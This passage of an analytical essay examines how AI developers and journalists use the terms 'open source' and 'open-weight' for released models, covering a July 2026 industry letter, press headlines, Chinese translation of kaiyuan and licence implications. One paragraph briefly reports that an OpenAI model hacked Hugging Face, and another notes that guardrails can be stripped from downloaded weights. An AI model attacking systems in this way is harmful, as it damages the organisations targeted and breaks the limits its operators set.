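| Google, Gemma | February 2024 | "open models" | Weights, deployment code | Google's own, restricts use |
| DeepSeek, R1 | January 2025 | "fully open-source" | Weights, deployment code, some training code | MIT |
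| Moonshot, Kimi K2 | July 2025 | "open-source" | Weights, deployment code | MIT with an added condition |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | August 2025 | "open-weight" | Weights, deployment code | Apache 2.0 |
| Meta, Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | "open-weight", "open sourcing the model weights" | Weights, deployment code | Apache 2.0 |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | "open-weight" | Weights, deployment code, fine-tuning tools | Meta's own, restricts commercial use |
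| Nvidia, Nemotron | Several versions | "open weights, training data, and recipes" | Weights, with data and methods for some versions | Varies by version |

### The July 2026 letter and its software analogy

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter of July 2026, uses its terms more carefully than most of these announcements. It uses "open source" five times, always for software, and calls models "open weight" or simply "open". Microsoft counts more than 270 companies and organisations among the signatories, including Meta, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Nvidia, which describe their own models in different ways.

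The signatories' definition covers models "that anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". It doesn't mention licences or the two of the four freedoms that concern passing on copies. The signatories presumably meant that anyone can get the files, since "anyone" would be too broad if it referred to permission. IntuitionLabs reports that the terms for multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, grant no licence to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies based there, although Europeans may use products that others build with the models.

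The letter that Microsoft published opens with the "open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s, who wanted developers everywhere to be able to "study, modify, and improve" programs. Their work now supports most of the internet, and the signatories say the United States faces "a similar choice" with AI. But those pioneers, who called their programs free software, insisted on having the source code, and most open-weight developers withhold its closest equivalent. So it isn't obvious that what worked for software will work for weights, and each benefit needs checking separately.

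Like open-source software, open-weight models are cheap to reuse. A business can build on a finished model without paying to train one, if the licence permits it. Adapting the model is also affordable. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) estimates that one H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough for a light form of fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, while changing all of Muse Glimmer's weights takes eight. Neither method requires Meta's training data.

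Open weights give customers some freedom from a single supplier. Meta lists seven companies that offer Muse Spark Open through their own services, and a customer who dislikes one can switch to another or run the model privately. But customers still depend on the developer for the next version. When HashiCorp restricted its licence in 2023, users of its Terraform program took the last open source version and continued developing it as OpenTofu. When Meta kept Muse Spark closed, Llama's users could keep fine-tuning the old weights, but they couldn't take over Llama's development on equal terms because Meta had the data, the training code and the computing budget. Publishing the data and code would have helped only those who could afford the computing.

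The evidence is less favourable to the claim that open release lets many people improve a model. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects and a review of earlier research. Most projects finish a model before they release it, with little outside help. Many users then take up the new model, but they soon switch to a newer one. Contributors to a model's page mostly try to improve its performance, while contributors to software often fix bugs and add features that everyone shares. The earlier research also found that 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads.

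Some of this would probably happen even if developers published everything, because a better model is released every few months and few volunteers can afford to retrain an old one. But collaboration can begin much earlier when a project is open from the start. BigScience had more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries while making BLOOM, and Marin, a newer project, does its research in public from the first day. In both cases outsiders could contribute before the weights existed, which isn't possible when a developer releases only the weights.

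The signatories credit open source software with creating "a shared foundation of knowledge" for later engineers. Weights alone add little to that foundation, because an engineer can use them without learning how to produce the next model. Technical reports help but leave out much of the data work. The signatories seem to recognise this gap, because they ask policymakers to invest in shared datasets and tools. They don't offer to publish their own training data, although a few, such as EleutherAI, already do.

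The security record of open-source software is weak support for the claim that releasing model weights improves security through transparency, because outsiders can test weights but can't read them like source code. It is also difficult to correct copies that attackers already have.

The analogy is weakest where the signatories use it to defend distillation, which they place in a tradition going back to "the rise of the open-source software movement". Open source programmers build on one another's work with permission, whereas a company that distils a closed model may be doing so against its developer's wishes. The letter distinguishes "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" from legitimate distillation but doesn't explain how to tell them apart, and the history of open source can't provide that explanation.

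The letter uses the term "open weights", though much of the argument depends on open source. Willison thinks the letter was clearly meant to prevent a ban or limits on open-weight models (Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*). If so, the term was accurate, since the weights were what the government might have restricted. The term also suited a coalition that included Mozilla, which had endorsed the Open Source Initiative's AI definition, and Meta, which the Initiative had criticised for years. It is a guess that this influenced the wording, because nobody has published an account of the drafting.

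### Why companies choose the words they do

Critics most often suspect that companies want an easy way to improve their reputation. jacobhaimes argues that people associate open source with fairness, safety and scientific progress, so a company can use the label to look public-spirited with little effort. Marcus says much the same about open-weight releases in general. The incentive is real, and it fits Meta's decision to keep using the label after the Initiative objected. But it explains less well why other companies stopped using it. In August 2025, OpenAI needed goodwill at least as much as Meta did and had a better licence than Llama's, but it still described its release as "open-weight".

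Firmer evidence links the choice of term to regulation. jacobhaimes reports that Meta and Mistral both lobbied for lighter rules for "open source" models. Zuckerberg lobbies openly in his August essay, asking the United States to rethink its policies on distillation and training data so that "American open source models" can lead. Fortune (2026) describes the essay as part of a coordinated media campaign that included an opinion piece in the *Wall Street Journal*. Zuckerberg wrote "open source" when addressing policymakers and "open-weight" when announcing the product, which suggests that regulation may have influenced his choice of term.

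This doesn't prove that he chose the word for its effect on regulators. The July letter was also lobbying, but it uses "open weight" throughout, and the PyTorch team wrote "open source" with no policy to promote. The label also brings little benefit by itself, at least in Europe, where Llama's licence doesn't qualify for the exemption whatever Meta calls it.

Habit explains the inconsistent use of "open source" and "open-weight" better than strategy does. A company manipulating the term "open source" would be unlikely to use both in the same post, as Meta's engineers did. NVIDIA also used both in one sentence, writing that Meta "returns to the open source ecosystem" with a "30B open-weight" model. Hugging Face put "open source!" in the title of its post on Muse Glimmer and greeted Meta's staff as "the OGs of open source LLMs". Many AI engineers were already calling any downloadable model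 "open source" in 2023, and people don't easily give up a term their colleagues understand. Habit doesn't excuse the inconsistency in formal announcements, though, because several people will usually have checked them.

Translation may partly explain why DeepSeek and Moonshot call their models "open source", because Chinese policy uses *kaiyuan* ("open source") broadly. But neither company has given this reason, and both wrote their announcements in English for an international audience that included many American engineers who use the term the same way. For DeepSeek, a simpler explanation is that R1 has an MIT licence.

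The best evidence that legal caution affects how companies describe their models is Google's explanation that it avoided "open source" partly because of its licence. OpenAI may have had similar reasons but hasn't given any. Marcus suggests another legal worry, that publishing training data would reveal how much of it is copyrighted. Zuckerberg's complaint about American restrictions on training data makes this more plausible. This worry would explain why a company withholds its data, but not what it calls the model, since Meta withheld the data in both 2023 and 2026 but used different terms.

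## How journalists use the terms

The July 2026 industry letter that Microsoft published calls models "open weight" or "open", and uses "open source" only for software. Several journalists who covered the letter still called the models "open source".

### Nine articles about one letter

Some journalists kept the signatories' term, "open-weight". Shepard (2026) never called a model open source in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, a Bloomberg story that Fortune carried. Neither did Chow (2026) in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, for the South China Morning Post. Fortune's own story, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026), used neither term in its headline but used "open-weight" in the text. Three days later, Axios used "open-weight" in the headline *Big Tech lines up in support of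 open-weight AI*.

Other outlets changed the term to "open-source" in headlines such as CyberScoop's *Microsoft, tech companies throw weight behind spread of open-source AI*, AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). The Chinese business news site Yicai published Lü's (2026) *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* ("25 giants raise the banner of open source; why are OpenAI and Anthropic silent?").

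The Chinese newspaper Global Times used both terms in an English commentary by Su (2026). The headline is *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, but the opening lines describe a post by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as support for "open-source AI models", although Huang had written "open models".

| Article | Term in the headline | Journalist's own terms for the models |
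|---|---|---|
| Shepard (Bloomberg, in Fortune) | Open-weight | Open-weight, open |
| Chow (South China Morning Post) | Open-weight | Open-weight, open |
| Lichtenberg (Fortune) | Neither | Open-weight, open |
| Axios | Open-weight | Open-weight, with one reference to a "debate over open source" |
| Su (Global Times) | Open-weight | Both |
| CyberScoop | Open-source | Both |
| AsiaOne | Open-source | Open-source |
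| SiliconANGLE | Open-source | Open-source |
| Lü (Yicai) | *Kaiyuan* (open source) | Both |

This sample is small and was selected partly because the wording differs, so the even split between headlines can't show which term is more common in the press. Some headlines used neither term. *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* (Miller, 2026) used "open AI models", and The Next Web's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) used "open AI" as a pun on the company's name. The second headline was soon out of date, because OpenAI signed over the weekend.

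Four of the nine journalists used both terms for the same kind of model without explaining the change, so a reader could reasonably think the terms referred to different things. CyberScoop reported that the companies wanted support for "open-source AI systems and code", then switched to "open weight" to explain how people can download a model and remove its guardrails. "Open weight" was the right term there, because removing guardrails depends on having the weights.

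### *Kaiyuan* and translation

The usual Chinese word for "open source", *kaiyuan* (开源), is a literal translation. Chinese writers also use it for models released without their training data. Lü describes Kimi K3 with the more exact phrase *kaifang quanzhong* (开放权重), or "open weights". In Lü's report that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on such models, the English "Open-weight" appears in brackets after the Chinese phrase, perhaps because some readers wouldn't know it. Lü also combines the two terms as *kaiyuan quanzhong* (开源权重), or "open-source weights".

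A speaker's meaning can change when a journalist translates "open" as *kaiyuan*. Huang wrote that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models". In Lü's Chinese version, the world needs frontier *biyuan* (闭源, "closed source") and frontier *kaiyuan*. Someone translating this back into English would probably write "open source", a term Huang didn't use in that sentence.

Claims by Chinese companies raise the same problem. Su reports that Moonshot called Kimi K3 the world's largest "open-source" model. If Moonshot said this in Chinese, it may have meant only that anyone could download the model. An English-speaking reader might take it to mean that the licence meets the open source definition, which it doesn't. Su later writes that China has explored "open-source models and open-weight models", as though these were separate groups.

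A translator can usually prevent this by checking what the company released. If it released the weights but not the training data and code, "open-weight" is the safer translation. But translation explains only a small part of the confusion, since SiliconANGLE and AsiaOne made the same substitution while working from a letter written in English.

### Muse Glimmer and The New York Times

On 10 August 2026, the day Meta released Muse Glimmer, Marcus accused The New York Times of having "bungled" the distinction between open-weight and open-source. He said Zuckerberg had correctly called the model open-weight, while the newspaper called it "open-source" in quotation marks, which he argued don't make a model any more open.

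Engadget also put "open source" in quotation marks in the headline of a story by Dent (2026), *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*. The marks could mean that Meta used the term or that the editor doubted it. Both are plausible, because Zuckerberg's essay repeatedly used "open source" and the Open Source Initiative would reject the description. Either way, readers can't learn from the marks that Meta withheld its training data, which is the fact they need. Marcus's complaint is fair on that point, though "bungled" seems harsh if the Times was only quoting Meta's term.

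SiliconANGLE changed a headline from *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) to *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Fortune also replaced "open-source" with "open-weight" in the headline of a story by Nolan (2026), *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. Neither outlet has said why.

The articles themselves still use the old term, "open-source". Nolan calls Muse Glimmer "a group of open-source models". SiliconANGLE uses "open-weights" for Muse Glimmer but calls Meta's previous release, more than a year earlier, its "last open-source AI model". That was presumably Llama 4, which has a restrictive licence, whereas Muse Glimmer has a standard open source one. The edited article therefore applies "open-source" to the less open model.

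### Errors about transparency

The most common mistake is to suggest that outsiders can check an open-weight model by reading its code. People can't find a flaw in a model's weights by reading them line by line. The letter's signatories wrote that researchers could examine how such models behave, but SiliconANGLE reported this as a benefit of language models whose "code is publicly available". It also credited the "open-source licensing model" with possible security improvements, although the letter never mentions licences.

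Lichtenberg used the accurate term but made a similar mistake, reporting that open-weight models let more researchers "audit code and patch vulnerabilities". The signatories' comparison between open models and open source software probably encouraged the mistake.

In an earlier example, from 2024, Nextgov covered the NTIA's report to the White House on public weights. The headline, *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, correctly referred to weights, but the first paragraph said the agency wanted the Biden administration to "embrace open-source code". The article also described weights as "mathematical operations", when they are the numbers used in those operations.

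Someone who read only that first paragraph would think the NTIA had given advice about publishing computer programs, and would struggle to see why the agency wanted to monitor the risks and perhaps restrict some releases. Further down, Nextgov made the subject clearer by quoting the NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, on the "wide availability of model weights". The reporter's sources were not much more consistent. In a single statement, an IBM executive praised the agency's "open weight AI models report" and its recognition of "open-source AI innovation".

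### Errors about risk and rights

An article can explain the difference between the terms and still mislead people about risk. Fierce Network's *Open-weight AI vs. open-source AI* tells businesses that the main risk of open-source AI is misuse, while the main risk of open-weight AI is that they can't see how a developer built the model. The concern about open-weight AI is reasonable, but the claim about open-source AI could lead readers to think that withholding the training data and code makes a model much harder to misuse. People can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model without the training data or code. An article that called every downloadable model "open source" and explained that anyone can alter it would inform a security officer better.

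Mistakes about rights matter most to businesses. In a July 2026 explainer that PBS republished, a researcher calls the first Llama "open-source" and contrasts it with the "open weight" models of DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have less restrictive terms. He reports the Open Source Initiative's objection to Llama's licence, but a reader who remembers only the labels will get the permissions backwards, because "open source" ordinarily means more freedom to reuse a work and he uses it for the model with more restrictive terms.

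A company misled by such a mistake could approve a model through its usual process for open source software. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, warns that open-weight models raise different legal and governance questions from traditional open source software. Before putting Muse Spark Open in a product, for example, the company would need to check Meta's commercial terms.

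The phrase "open-source AI ban" in SiliconANGLE's headline could also mislead readers about what the government was considering. The article is about possible limits on models, particularly Chinese ones, but a programmer might think the ban would extend to the many open-source tools that people use to build and run AI.

### When "open source" is harmless shorthand

Calling an open-weight model "open-source" does not mislead readers when the story depends only on someone being able to download and run the model. AsiaOne reported that after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, the company defended itself with a "Chinese open-source model" because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. Axios, covering the same episode, used the phrase "open models it could run itself". Axios's wording is more precise, but readers of either article would understand what happened, because Hugging Face's defence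 did not depend on whether it could inspect the training data.

In August, the PBS *NewsHour* called Muse Glimmer an open-source model and said people could download it, change it and "use it however they want". That description of the permissions is accurate, because Hugging Face lists the model under Apache 2.0. The programme didn't claim that Meta had also published the training data, though viewers might wrongly assume this. The same explanation would have been wrong about Muse Spark Open two months later, because of its commercial restrictions.

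A short explanation can keep either label from misleading readers. When Nolan reported Meta's plan to "open the weights" of Muse Spark 1.2, she explained that this meant releasing the model's trained parameters for anyone to download, inspect and modify. Readers then knew what Meta planned to release, even though she used "open-source" elsewhere in the article. Her explanation would have been more useful if she had also named what Meta was keeping and said that the licence might limit some users.

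### Style guides and counts

Journalists seem to have little formal guidance on the two terms. The *Associated Press Stylebook*, a standard reference for American newsrooms, expanded its chapter on AI in May 2026. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) lists new entries for "AI agent", "AI slop" and "vibe coding", but none for "open source" or "open weight". The list covers only additions, so the book may have advice on the terms elsewhere. No other major news style guide is known to have published a rule on the distinction, although Ars Technica has explained its choice of "open weights".

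Some of the Associated Press's existing advice would help. Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* announced an earlier set of ten AI terms that includes "training data", so journalists already have an approved term for what most developers leave out. The 2026 entry on "vibe coding" advises them to avoid that phrase outside quotations and use clearer language. A similar rule for "open source" AI would let reporters quote Zuckerberg while saying in their own words that Meta had published the weights but not the data.

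No one appears to have published a count of how often news organisations have used each term over time. The closest study is *One of Silicon Valley’s Most Divisive Topics*, by Paris, Guo and Moon. They searched for coverage of AI openness from January 2020 to March 2025 in four American newspapers, France's *Le Monde* and the English-language *China Daily*, and found 223 relevant articles. One researcher read each article in full and coded how it discussed openness.

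Paris and colleagues concluded that inaccurate terminology, misleading information and describing models as simply "open" or "closed" were hindering public debate. One example they give is calling AI models "open source software". The American articles they studied came from *The Wall Street Journal* (45), *The New York Times* (32), *The Washington Post* (22) and *USA Today* (5). Only 16 of all the articles they studied appeared before June 2023, and coverage rose sharply after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

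These figures measure interest in the subject, not the spread of either term. The study also ended more than a year before the July letter, so it can't show whether "open-weight" has since become more common. A useful count would have to separate references to models from references to software, and journalists' own words from quotations, which a simple search for "open source" wouldn't do.

### The argument from ordinary usage

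A journalist might answer all these complaints by saying that "open source" has changed its meaning, because words mean what people use them to mean, whatever a standards body prefers. Programmers objected for decades when newspapers used "hacker" to mean a criminal, but that became the usual meaning. By this reasoning, if most people now call any downloadable model "open source", the term is correct in that sense.

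There is good evidence that many people call open-weight AI "open source". In 2023 Seger and colleagues observed that the term had become "disjointed" from open source licence requirements. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) accepts that what laypeople call open source AI is really open-weight AI, and Smith and colleagues note that people often equate the two. Hugging Face uses the term in this broad sense, and many Chinese writers use *kaiyuan* ("open source") the same way.

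This evidence shows that a broad sense exists, but not that it has replaced the narrow one. Fortune and SiliconANGLE wouldn't have needed to change their headlines if their editors thought the terms were interchangeable. "Open-weight" isn't fully established either. One headline for TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* used "open-weighted AI", which suggests somebody on the staff was unfamiliar with the term.

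The broad sense also causes more trouble than the newer sense of "hacker" did, because both meanings of "open source" appear in the same stories. For example, a journalist who calls the first Llama "open source" hides the difference between its freely licensed code and its restricted weights. Readers still associate the term with published source code, so they may believe that outsiders can inspect a model as they would a program. *Beyond the Binary* likewise warns that "open-source" often overstates how transparent an AI release is.

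Common usage can justify the broad sense of "open source" in conversation, or in a story where all that matters is that people can download the model. It is a weaker justification in a story about security audits, licences or regulation. The narrower sense still has practical consequences under European law, and a newspaper reader told that Llama 4 is "open source" could wrongly conclude that Meta qualifies for the AI Act's documentation exemption.
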